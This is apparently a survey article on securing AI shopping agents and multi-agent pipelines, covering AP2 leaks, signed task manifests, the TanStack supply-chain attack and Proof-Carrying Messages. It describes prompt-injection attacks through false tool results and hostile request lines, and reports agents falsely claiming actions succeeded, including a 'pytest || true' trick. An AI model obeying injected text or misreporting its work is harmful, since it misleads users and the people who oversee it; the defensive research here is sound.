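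Vault Whisper exploits a step that happens before any mandate exists, when the agent asks the wallet which cards the user has. In the sample code, the agent can put anyone's email address in this request. The leak exposes a label, such as the card's brand and last four digits, but not the card number. AP2 makes the wallet responsible for confirming that an agent may use a card, so the flaw is partly in the sample code. Properly checking that the account belongs to the logged-in user would stop the leak. Google has accepted the leak as a bug of moderate severity and is working on a fix.

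The signatures also leave out inputs other than product text and card lookups. In August, Aviv and colleagues published a list of 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. They assumed sound cryptography and correct implementation of AP2's rules, so none of the threats depends on forging a mandate. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. It is not yet known how many of these weaknesses commercial products will share.

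### The proposed defence, A-VIP

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks don't try to recognise suspicious text. They compare the steps of the purchase with the user's login, the product listing and the user's request:

- **Card lookups:** The agent sends only a session number. The wallet identifies the user from the login and returns a single-use token tied to that session, cart and merchant. The agent has no way to name another customer, so Vault Whisper fails.
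- **Carts:** A-VIP keeps a copy of the identifier, price and currency of each product on display. It rejects a cart that contains anything else, changes a price, doesn't add up, or pays a merchant other than the one that displayed the product. This blocks Branded Whisper.
- **Spending:** If the user set no budget and the cart contains a more expensive product than the cheapest one that meets the request, A-VIP asks the user to confirm.

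The checks on lookups and carts use only comparisons and arithmetic, so an attacker can't evade them by rewording the text. They rejected no legitimate purchases in the tests. But they need an accurate copy of what was displayed. Louck and colleagues have the shopping agent make this copy and assume that the agent is honest, whereas AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. For the checks to work under AP2's assumption, the copy would have to be made by ordinary code that the language model can't influence.

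A-VIP can't block Selection Whisper because the cart contains a real product at its displayed price. A user who honestly preferred the expensive product could produce the same cart, so nothing in the signed data distinguishes the two cases. In the tests, the cart checks accepted all 68 carts from successful Selection attacks. The spending rule flagged all 68, but it also flags honest purchases. Louck and colleagues tested the rule on 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It asked for confirmation on all 16 that stated no budget and on none of the 8 that stated one.

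They conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic. If a user allows up to $400, a false claim could move the agent from a $250 product to a $349 one without exceeding the budget, and the rule as they describe it would apparently not prompt the user. The rule also misses false claims that favour the cheapest product, and it only helps users who read the question before approving.

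### Verifiable Intent and similar records

Several other systems sign records of purchases. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, gives the parties proof of what the user authorized. Louck and colleagues point out that this helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent bad purchases. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, Google and Mastercard have given Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group will use it and AP2 as starting points for specifications on purchases by agents. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for checkout between agents and shops, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signature, so that the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's. Another proposal, Zero-Trust Runtime Verification, adds single-use nonces to AP2 to prevent replay, but its designers say that misleading text remains an open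 problem.

The signatures in all of these systems cover the items, the price, the parties and the permission to pay, but not the agent's decision to choose this product over the others. That decision is much of what the user delegates. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes agents that decide "if, when, and how to transact" based on the user's instructions.

A signed record of the decision would have to include the user's criteria, the products the agent compared and what it read about each. If merchants also signed their product pages, an investigator could prove that a merchant had made a false claim, though only after the agent had acted on it. The record would also lack any information that the merchant's pages leave out. In an automated check of 330 online shops, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found only 18 whose published terms were enough to determine the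 full cost of a purchase.

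## Signed task requirements passed between agents

AP2's mandates fix the terms of a purchase. The same approach could protect the terms of any task that one agent hands to another, such as a rule about who may access a company's network. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Signed but Not Safe* (November 2026), a preregistered study, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before running the experiment.

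In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request and writes instructions for the others. The other agents never see the request, so they can follow the user's requirements only if the instructions reproduce those requirements correctly.

### Loss and tampering

Even without an attacker, a requirement can disappear when an agent leaves it out of a summary. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured this kind of loss in simulated identity checks on bank customers. In some cases, the right decision depended on a fact that one agent discovered and another needed. With Qwen2.5-32B, a three-stage pipeline lost the fact in 9 of 16 such cases, and an orchestrator with subagents lost it in 22 of 26. A single agent doing the whole job made no handoffs and lost none. GPT-4.1 mini lost the fact in only 1 of 30 cases in the pipeline and 1 of 18 with subagents.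 The bank failed to escalate risky cases when agents dropped a warning sign, and escalated harmless ones when they dropped evidence that cleared a customer.

Restrictions seem especially easy to lose. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that summaries tend to keep the facts needed for the next step and drop the limits on their use. For example, a summary might mention an appointment with an immigration lawyer but omit the instruction not to tell the coordinator about it. On a scale where 1 means every restriction survived, free-text summaries scored about 0.80 and summaries limited to 25 words about 0.57, though both kinds kept nearly all the operational facts. Signing each message would not reveal the loss. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that every exchange can be valid on its own even though a summary has dropped something a later decision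 needs.

Tampering is deliberate and needs a different remedy from accidental omission. An explicit list of requirements makes it easier to notice that one is missing, but an attacker can forge an entry in the list. A signature reveals the forgery but can't restore a requirement that the orchestrator left out before signing.

### One requirement from request to decision

One of the 48 test requests concerns access to IT systems. The agents have to decide whether to switch on administrator access, a security review and a vendor's remote connection (VPN). Two rules are mandatory: administrator access requires a security review, and the VPN must be off if there is a review. The team would like both administrator access and the VPN, which the rules together forbid. The request also includes irrelevant sentences and a withdrawn rule that the orchestrator should ignore.

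The VPN rule passes through the system as follows:

1. The orchestrator copies the rule word for word from the request. It also writes the rule as a condition that a program can evaluate: if the review is 1, the VPN must be 0.
2. Ordinary code discards the item if the quoted sentence does not occur in the request or the condition is malformed. It puts the remaining items into a list called a manifest, adds a task number and a nonce, and signs the result.
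3. Code checks the signature when the manifest arrives, and the system stops if the check fails.
4. One worker agent proposes settings for administrator access and the review, and another proposes a setting for the VPN. A third agent, the merger, makes the final decision.
5. Code tests the decision against every condition in the manifest. If the decision turns on both the review and the VPN, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision still breaks a condition, the system refuses to act.

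No language model has access to the signing key. The original runs used an HMAC rather than a true signature. The same secret key creates and checks an HMAC code, so the code could not have shown which of several agents had signed. The researchers later repeated all 832 recorded checks with Ed25519 signatures and got the same result each time.

They ran every request without interference and under four threats:

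- A relay agent shortens the orchestrator's message to at most 120 words. This threat involves no attacker.
- A relay rewrites one requirement in transit. In the example, it changes the VPN rule to mere advice.
- A worker receives a false tool result, which claims that the user has revised the requirement.
- The merger receives a false tool result, which claims that the requirement is only advisory.

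### Results with Qwen3-8B

A decision is unsafe here if the system carries it out even though it breaks a requirement in the original request. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an unsafe decision, with 48 runs per cell. The free-text and JSON versions had no check on the final decision. The last column shows how often the system with signed manifests refused to act.

| Threat | Free text | JSON | JSON with a model as checker | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest | Refusals, signed manifest |
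|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 56.2 | 18.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 39.6 |
| Shortened message | 75.0 | 56.2 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 39.6 |
| Requirement rewritten in transit | 91.7 | 91.7 | 52.1 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 97.9 |
| False tool result to worker | 75.0 | 64.6 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 37.5 |
| False tool result to merger | 60.4 | 52.1 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 41.7 |

Averaged over the three attacks, the rate of unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with JSON to 35.4% with unsigned manifests and 9.0% with signed ones. The manifest and its code check therefore removed about 34 points, and the signature another 26. Much of what the code check caught was ordinary error, since Qwen3-8B made unsafe decisions in 56.2% of JSON runs without any attack.

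The signature made a difference only when the relay rewrote a requirement. Without a signature, the code checked the decision against the forged rule and approved it, and 79.2% of runs ended in an unsafe decision. Signing reduced this to zero because an altered manifest fails signature verification. But rejecting the altered manifest doesn't recover the original requirement. The system refused to act in 97.9% of these signed runs and completed no task correctly, so an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work.

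Manifests also didn't help the agents make more correct decisions. With no attack, 43.8% of runs ended in a correct decision whether the agents used JSON or signed manifests. Manifests did turn many wrong decisions into refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a good tradeoff for payments or access control, where a person can resolve a refusal more easily than a harmful action.

A signature also fails if someone harmlessly rewords the manifest. This happened in only 2.1% of runs with the shortening relay, which had instructions to preserve the format. Chen and colleagues expect more failures with a relay that compresses more aggressively.

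### Checking with code or with a model

In the runs with signed manifests, a language model also judged the merger's first decision. It received the same information as the code, but its verdict had no effect. Across the two threats that used false tool results, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code flagged 78.7% of them and the model 59.0%. The model also flagged correct decisions more often than the code did, by 42.9 percentage points in a sample of 28.

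Code evaluates a condition exactly, so it misses a violation only if the manifest is wrong. When the researchers supplied manifests containing the true requirements, no decisions were unsafe under any threat. Code's advantage over a model checker is less certain for other models. The two tested later broke a requirement in only 4 and 11 first decisions, too few for a useful comparison. The researchers also did not try a stronger model as the checker.

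*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with code that accepts a message only if most copies sent by different routes match. The code used no extra language-model tokens, whereas the judge raised token use to 35 times the baseline. The judge also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in one agent framework, though none in another. The difference in token use was much smaller in Chen and colleagues' study. With no attack, adding a model checker to JSON raised token use by 52%, and switching to unsigned manifests with a code check raised it by 22%.

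Code can only check requirements that someone can state as exact conditions. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) notes that a program can check that a company keeps logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". Models are also unreliable at telling the two kinds of requirement apart. Given 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable by code and Llama 3.1 classed 145. Chen and colleagues tested only exact conditions, so their results may not carry over to tasks governed by rules like these.

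### Results with two other models

The researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-12b. Signed manifests again prevented every unsafe decision when the relay rewrote a requirement. But these models already followed JSON instructions well, and with no attack the manifests increased unsafe decisions from 2.8% to 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% with gemma-4-12b. Correct decisions fell from 97.2% to 63.9% and from 91.7% to 77.8%, respectively.

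The cause was mistakes in writing the manifests. For 8 of 36 requests, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest. In other cases the orchestrator wrote a condition incorrectly, and the code enforced the wrong rule. A model that already follows instructions well therefore gains protection against tampering but may complete less of its work. All three models tested were small, and none was a company's flagship. Larger models may write more accurate manifests.

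### Hostile text before signing

In a follow-up test, the researchers added one hostile line to the request before the orchestrator read it. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. Checking that each quotation occurs in the request does not catch this attack, because the hostile line is part of the request.

With signed manifests, the rate of unsafe decisions rose to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In each of these cases, the manifest was already wrong when the code signed it. With JSON, the rates were 79.2%, 72.2% and 97.2%. Manifests therefore still helped Qwen3-8B considerably, mainly because the code caught violations of requirements that the hostile line had not mentioned. The two models that made fewer mistakes without an attack were the most vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably,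 including hostile ones.

Wang and colleagues found that results similarly depended on content when they gave agents a structured list of who could receive each piece of information. None of 48 test outputs leaked anything when the list was correct, but 44 did when it was corrupted.

Chen and colleagues propose eight rules for checking a manifest before signing it, and they wrote a program that applies six of them. The program requires each item to quote the user's own text, to contain a word of obligation such as "must", and to include any exceptions. It also searches the request for obligations that are missing from the manifest. If any check fails, the program does not sign the manifest. It omits the rules that the user must confirm items with irreversible effects and that a hash of the request must be stored so that others can repeat the checks.

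The researchers applied the program to their recorded runs. It blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that had followed the hostile line, but it also refused some harmless requests:

| Model | Unsafe decisions, no hostile line | Unsafe decisions, hostile line | Harmless requests refused by the new checks | Change in correct decisions on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% | −8.3 points |
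| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% | −2.8 points |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% | 0.0 points |

Of the 22 harmless requests refused with Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have led to a correct decision. Another 7 would have led to an unsafe decision, and 11 would have ended without any decision.

All 76 blocked cases failed the check for missing obligations. Labels showing which text came from the user made no difference to any result. But the test was easy, because the researchers took some of the program's word lists from the hostile lines themselves. They point out that an attacker could get past the program by having the orchestrator quote the user's real sentence but change a value in the condition. For example, the manifest could quote the rule that the VPN must be off next to a condition that requires it to be on. A user who reads the conditions could spot this, but the researchers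 did not test user confirmation.

### Paul and Nandy's six-agent test

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report a much better result for signing. They built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, using 50 hostile texts for each. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent do something outside its permitted role. Their defence attached a signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The record named the agent that wrote the message, the task that produced it and the earlier contributors.

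Signing task requirements reduced the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination of the other agents from 28% to 18%. The success rate stayed at 43% for attacks through tool outputs and at 19% for attacks through user input.

The 2.8% is surprisingly low. Paul and Nandy argue that signing works because an attacker who injects instructions can't forge a signature. But an agent tricked by hostile text can sign the resulting message with its own valid key, as in the refund example, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one. One of the attacks they say signing prevents begins with a "compromised agent" that puts instructions in its output.

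Several test designs could explain the result. The researchers may have inserted hostile messages into the channel between agents without a key, in which case signature checks would stop them. A separate program may have held the keys and refused to sign suspicious messages. Or the receiving agents may have used the provenance records to reject messages based on outside documents. Only the last two defences would help against an agent that has already been tricked.

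Paul and Nandy specify that the signatures use Ed25519, that receivers verify them and quarantine unsigned messages, and that the attacker controls content but not the agents. They don't specify who holds the keys, how the hostile messages entered the channel, or whether a receiver ever rejects a correctly signed message because of its provenance.

Their figures are also hard to reconcile. The 31% is an average over four attacks, and they say signing prevents three of them. The fourth, which floods the orchestrator with long messages, succeeded 28% of the time before signing. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left this one alone, the average would be 7%. For the average to reach 2.8%, the flooding attack's success rate would have had to fall to 11% or less, and they do not explain why signing would do that.

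Paul and Nandy also used old models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024) and reported the highest success rate among the three for each attack. Current models may resist these texts better, or fail in other ways. But newer models would not change what a signature can prove, so it would still matter who holds the keys.

### An attacker who has the key

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their system, a validator agent approves tasks and an executor agent carries them out on an email database. The researchers replaced the validator with a compromised program that held the signing key and approved everything.

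The executor carried out every unsafe task when it checked only for a validly signed approval, just as it did with no defence. It carried out none of them when it checked each action against a separate policy. The policy check worked because it used neither the validator's opinion nor any retrieved text. The researchers write that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission". They add that signatures should still stop attackers who lack the key, but they did not test this.

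The comparison used a single run of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. The policy in that run contained the correct answer for each task, so the run shows that the executor followed the policy, but not that a realistic policy would block unsafe actions. In further runs with both checks on, a hand-written list of permitted actions also blocked every unsafe task. However, the same team wrote the list and the tasks, whereas a company's policy would have to cover requests its authors had not seen.

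## The TanStack attack: valid provenance on malicious software

In that experiment the researchers gave the attacker a signing key, but on May 11, 2026, a real attacker obtained the means to sign as TanStack, a project that publishes free software for building websites, and released malicious packages with genuine provenance records. Although software packages are not agent messages, the attack was a large test of provenance under real conditions, and coding agents install such packages as part of their work. One TanStack package has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to the security company Snyk.

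### What build provenance records

Programmers often publish source code in a repository that anyone can read, but users install a package built from that code. The build process fetches other software the code needs, converts files and runs tests, so a user can't tell what is in the package by reading the source code.

Build provenance is a signed statement that links the two. It lists the package's hash, the repository and branch that the code came from, the file of build instructions, and the build platform, which is the service that ran those instructions (GitHub Actions, in TanStack's case). Before installing a package, a user's software can check the signature, recompute the hash, and compare the repository and platform with the expected ones. A package built from an altered copy of the code in another repository may have a valid signature, but it fails the check because the repository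 is wrong.

GitHub gives TanStack's release process a temporary identity token, which the process can exchange for a signing certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service. npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, accepts the same kind of token as permission to publish. A project that works this way has no permanent signing key or stored password to steal, but any program that obtains the token can both publish and sign.

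The SLSA framework grades provenance by how hard it is to forge. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package came about, with or without a signature | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Takes a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

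### The attack

Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. In outline, the attack went as follows:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can do with an open project. An automatic check ran the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it.
2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded files that TanStack's release process also used. The attacker then withdrew the proposal.
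3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated and harmless change, which started the release process. It loaded the altered files and so ran the attacker's code.
4. The attacker's code took the release process's identity token and used it to publish packages.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, npm received 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each. Installing one ran a program that stole keys and passwords from the user's computer and tried to infect any packages the user maintained. The infection spread to more than 170 packages, according to the SLSA project. The packages listed in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) include software for building agents, such as Mistral's client library, an agent toolkit from the automation company UiPath and several MCP packages.

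At about 19:50 an outside researcher reported the attack with a full analysis. TanStack had no alarm of its own, and it couldn't withdraw most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't allow this once other packages depend on them. They stayed available for hours until npm's staff removed them. Users were therefore at risk for much longer than the six-minute window described in Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026), which covers only the time the attacker took to publish. The effects on some victims lasted longer still. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* traces an extortion case, still under investigation in June, to the attack of May 11.

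### What the attestations stated

Kurmi reproduces the provenance record of one malicious package. It contains these statements:

- The source repository was TanStack/router.
- The branch was "main", which holds the project's official code.
- The build instructions were TanStack's usual release file.
- The build platform was a machine hosted by GitHub.
- The build was a particular run of the release process, identified by a web address.

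All of this was true, and a user who compared the record with what TanStack normally publishes would have found no difference. But the package contained a 2.3 MB malicious file that was not part of the official code.

The record left out how the file got there. SLSA's format doesn't directly record what a build reads from a cache, and its list of other software that went into the build may be incomplete even at Level 3. The format also lets the build steps supply the package's hash, so the platform doesn't have to confirm that the official instructions produced that package. TanStack's tests failed, so the release process skipped its publishing step, and the packages came from the attacker's code running alongside it rather than from the official instructions.

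The record also could not show whether TanStack's maintainers wanted these packages published. A build platform cannot observe that, and stronger cryptography would not have helped. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* warns that if a release process is badly secured, the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build".

### The dispute over Level 3

Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which TanStack credits with discovering the attack. Kurmi's article said the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, which would mean that the attacker had defeated the highest build level. Press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated the claim.

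The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the build platform met only Level 2. In the attack, one build put false entries into a shared cache, those entries influenced a later build, and code in the later build accessed the signing identity. Level 3 forbids all three, and the project argues that a platform meeting it would have blocked this route.

The project is right about the level, and it made the distinction before the attack. When npm introduced provenance three years earlier, SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) described it as Level 2 and announced a separate tool for reaching Level 3. GitHub also describes its own attestation service as Level 2 by default. But the mistake was easy to make, because records at both levels use the same format and identify the platform but not the level. Users have to find out separately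 how well the platform protects its builds.

The levels differ in whether the process being recorded can reach the identity that signs the record. At Level 2, the token may be available on the machine where the build steps run, so any code that gets into the build can use it. At Level 3, a separate part of the platform writes or verifies the record and signs it with a secret that the build steps can't reach. Malicious code in the build can still produce a malicious package, but it can't sign a false account of where the package came from. Likewise, a log of an agent's tool calls is weak evidence for the agent's claims if the agent can write entries in the log or use the key that signs it.

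Isolating the cache would have helped TanStack more than isolating the signing identity, because it would have kept the attacker's code out of the release process. With only the signing secret isolated, the attacker could still have used the token to publish packages without a Level 3 record, and these would have harmed everyone whose software didn't require one.

Level 3 also moves trust from one party to another. On GitHub, a project reaches it by using shared build instructions instead of writing its own. The SLSA project acknowledges that users then have to trust whoever controls those instructions.

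It also acknowledges that even Level 3 doesn't show that the code was written in good faith. The SLSA specification describes the level as "limited to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely". A maintainer who writes malware can build it on a Level 3 platform and receive a genuine Level 3 attestation. So can an outsider who persuades a maintainer to accept a malicious change. The current version of SLSA has separate levels for source code, which can require two people to review each change. However, the specification lists reviewers who are tricked, or who approve without reading, as problems it doesn't address.

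A package's dependencies raise a similar problem, because their levels do not affect the package's own level. If another project had built its package on a Level 3 platform on the evening of May 11 and fetched the latest TanStack release, the malware would have run inside that build, even though the platform isolated it from every other build.

Kurmi wrote that provenance confirms which process produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended", and the SLSA project made the same distinction in its reply, so the two sides agree on the main point. They still disagree about whether the attack discredits Level 3. It doesn't, because nobody had applied Level 3 to these packages.

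### What would have caught the packages

heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the kind of check that ran outsiders' code and has switched off its shared caches. In June, GitHub restricted less trusted processes' ability to change caches that others use. These repairs close the route used in May. Other measures could catch malicious packages that arrive by another route.

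Both release runs ended in failure, which was the clearest sign of trouble because a failed run should not publish anything. The provenance record contained the address of the run, so a program could have looked up the result, but the usual tools for checking provenance don't do this. The SLSA project estimates that an alarm for packages from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

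Such a check works better for detecting a malicious release than for blocking it. According to the timestamps in Linsley's postmortem, npm received the first batch of packages eight seconds before GitHub marked the run as failed, and the second batch six seconds before. A registry that looked up the result on receiving a package would have found the run still in progress, so it would have to hold each package until the run ended. It was also partly luck that the runs failed, because the attacker's code happened to break TanStack's tests. Linsley notes that a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

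Another safeguard is to require a person's approval for each release. TanStack's arrangement with npm had no such step, so any code in the release process could publish. GitHub, which runs npm, introduced an optional approval step in May. A new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second form of login, which the build doesn't have. With this step in place, TanStack's maintainers would have seen 84 unexpected versions. But on a normal release day, a maintainer might approve a malicious version along with the genuine ones.

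Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install a new version. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates, has by default ignored versions less than three days old. Three days would have been more than enough here, since the first public report came within half an hour. Most users would also have lost little by waiting, because OSV's advisory on the attack, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), dates the last good version of most affected packages to March 15.

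A waiting period helps only if someone examines the package in the meantime. In this case, security companies that scan new packages examined it, and would have done so even if every ordinary user had waited. Dependabot's delay doesn't apply to security fixes, which users need quickly. It also covers only the updates Dependabot proposes, so an agent that installs the newest version of a package directly isn't protected.

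Independent rebuilding is a form of corroboration that tests the package itself. Another party builds the same source code on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. This would have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, because a rebuild from the official code would not have contained the attacker's file. In Kurmi's comparison of one package, the clean version had 101 files and took up 0.87 MB, while the malicious version had 124 files and took up 3.2 MB.

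An exact comparison requires a reproducible build, one that always turns the same source into the same bytes. Many builds are not reproducible, for example because they insert the current time. In that case, a rebuilder can still look for unexplained files, or users can install the rebuilder's version instead of the original. The SLSA specification has a label for packages that at least two builders have reproduced. Different organisations must operate the build platforms, and the issuer of the label must trust them.

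Having separate operators build the same package is not enough if the builds share a corrupted input. A second builder that loaded files from TanStack's cache would probably have reproduced the malware and confirmed the package as genuine. The same would happen if both builders downloaded the same malicious dependency, or if the malicious code were in the official source. Agents that compare websites face the same problem when the sites have copied one another.

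## Messages that carry log records as proof

In the TanStack attack, malicious code inside the build could reach the identity that signed the build's provenance record. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol Ghosh published in October 2026, is designed to prevent this in messages between agents and follows the same principle as SLSA. When agent A tells agent B that the tests passed, A attaches a separate program's records of the test run, and B checks them before acting.

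### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

Language-model agents often report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed runs by customer-service agents using models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. This suggests independent checks reduce false reports, but Advani cautions that a single set of tasks isn't enough to establish this.

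A second model that reads the transcript is a poor check. When Advani's best judge was limited to flagging 10% of runs for review, it found 13% of the false reports, compared with about 10% for random flagging. Coding agents also overreport success. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 reported success on every task, but manual checks confirmed only 57%.

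PCM therefore distinguishes two kinds of result. A T1 result is the agent's own report of what a tool did. A T2 result comes from an executor, a separate program that runs the tool for the agent and reports the outcome.

### How a Merkle log works

PCM stores its records in an append-only Merkle log, a list that its operator can extend but can't alter without leaving evidence. The log uses the format that *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines for logging website certificates. Website owners can use public certificate logs to notice certificates issued without permission.

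Suppose the log holds eight records, and A wants to prove to B that record 6, a passing test run, is among them. The log's operator computes a tree of hashes:

- It hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8.
- It hashes these in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and likewise for h34, h56 and h78.
- It pairs the results again to get h1234 and h5678.
- It hashes those two together to get a single value, the root.

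The operator signs the root and the number of records in a statement called a checkpoint. A sends B the checkpoint, record 6 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h5, h78 and h1234. B hashes record 6 to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234 to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, record 6 is in the log in exactly that form. The number of hashes in the proof grows slowly with the size of the log, and a log of a million records needs only 20.

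The tree also makes later changes detectable. When the log held four records, its root was h1234. To show anyone who kept that root that the new log extends the old one, the operator sends h5678, which can be hashed with h1234 to give the new root. If the operator had changed record 2, it could not find a hash that combines with h1234 to give the new root.

An operator could still keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore advise treating each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is for an outside party, called a witness, to also sign each checkpoint, but only if it is consistent with every earlier one the witness has seen. PCM makes witnesses optional. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a witness signs the same checkpoints as the log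 with a separate key. Web certificates may also come to use this idea. Under the IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), each certificate would contain an inclusion proof and the signatures of outside parties.

If B trusts the operator completely, a plain signature on each record would prove as much as the tree does. The tree is useful because one signature covers many records, and because witnesses and auditors can detect an operator that rewrites the log's history.

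### From a tool call to a proven claim

In PCM, a service called the signer operates the log and holds all the keys. A test result reaches B as follows:

1. A asks to run the tests. The signer applies the company's policy, which may allow the call, refuse it or require a person's approval, and logs the decision.
2. An executor runs the tests and reports the result to the signer, which logs it as T2. If A had run the tests itself, the signer would have logged A's report as T1.
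3. A writes a message to B and attaches the relevant records with their inclusion proofs.
4. The signer adds the time and a nonce and signs the whole message. It refuses if A has named another agent as the sender.
5. B checks the signature, the proofs and the records against public keys that its operator has pinned. It does not need to contact A or the signer.

The signer assigns T1 or T2 based on which program reported the result, so A can't upgrade its own report by writing "T2" in it. A message with one claim and its proof takes up only 4 to 6 kilobytes, and B checks it in about a millisecond, although A may have to wait a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest records.

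Version 0.1 of PCM supports four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent connected to a particular host, and that it wrote a file with particular contents. B gives each claim one of three results:

- **Proven:** The evidence is valid, and a record that A did not write establishes the claim.
- **Unproven:** A attached no evidence, the only support is A's own report, or B can't tell whether a record matches the claim.
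- **Failed:** The evidence is invalid, contradicts the claim or contains nothing that supports it, or the claim itself breaks PCM's rules.

B rejects the whole message if any claim in it fails verification. If no claim fails but some are unproven, B may accept the message but should treat the unproven claims as supported only by A's word.

A T1 report never counts as proof because logging it shows only that A made the report, not that the report is true.

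*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes an earlier system that checks a model's claims against signed receipts for its tool calls. If the model reports five search results and the receipt lists three, the software detects the difference. Ghosh points out that checking these receipts requires the secret key used to sign them, so an agent at another company couldn't do it. But Basu's software keeps every receipt from a session and can detect a call that the model leaves out, whereas in PCM, B sees only the records that A chooses to send.

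### The refund request

To prove that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on order 81, A sends three linked records: the signer's decision to consult a person, the question it asked Alice, and her answer.

The answer alone would not be enough, because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. A could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, get Alice to approve it, and show B that Alice had approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft of PCM was vulnerable to this trick. The other two records show which call Alice was answering.

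Ghosh's test cases include these variations on A's request for $120:

| Change to the request | B's verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Accept |
| A adds that the tests passed, with no evidence | Accept as unproven |
| A adds that the tests passed, with only its own report | Accept as unproven |
| A adds that the tests passed, with the executor's record | Accept |
| As above, but the executor's command succeeds even when the tests fail | Reject |
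| A changes one character of a record's hash | Reject |
| A asks for $500 | Reject |

The fifth case involves a command such as `pytest || true`, which reports success even if the tests fail. The executor's record of it is genuine but doesn't prove that the tests passed, so PCM accepts only plain commands that begin with one of 42 known ways to run tests.

If a customer's email convinces A that a manager has approved a refund, A has no record to prove it. But the email could still lead A to request a refund that is unnecessary but covered by Alice's real approval.

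### Permissions that can only narrow

Alice's approval is a grant, a signed permission that names an agent, a type of request, some conditions and an expiry time. In Ghosh's example, A can't pass the grant on. Suppose Alice had allowed this, and A wants to let agent C request refunds of up to $150 on order 81. A asks the signer for a new grant, and the signer checks that each of Alice's conditions follows from one of the new ones. "At most $150" implies "at most $200", and the new grant repeats the condition on the order, so the signer issues it as long as it expires no later than Alice's. The signer would refuse a grant for "at most $50" on any order, because it lacks the condition on the order.

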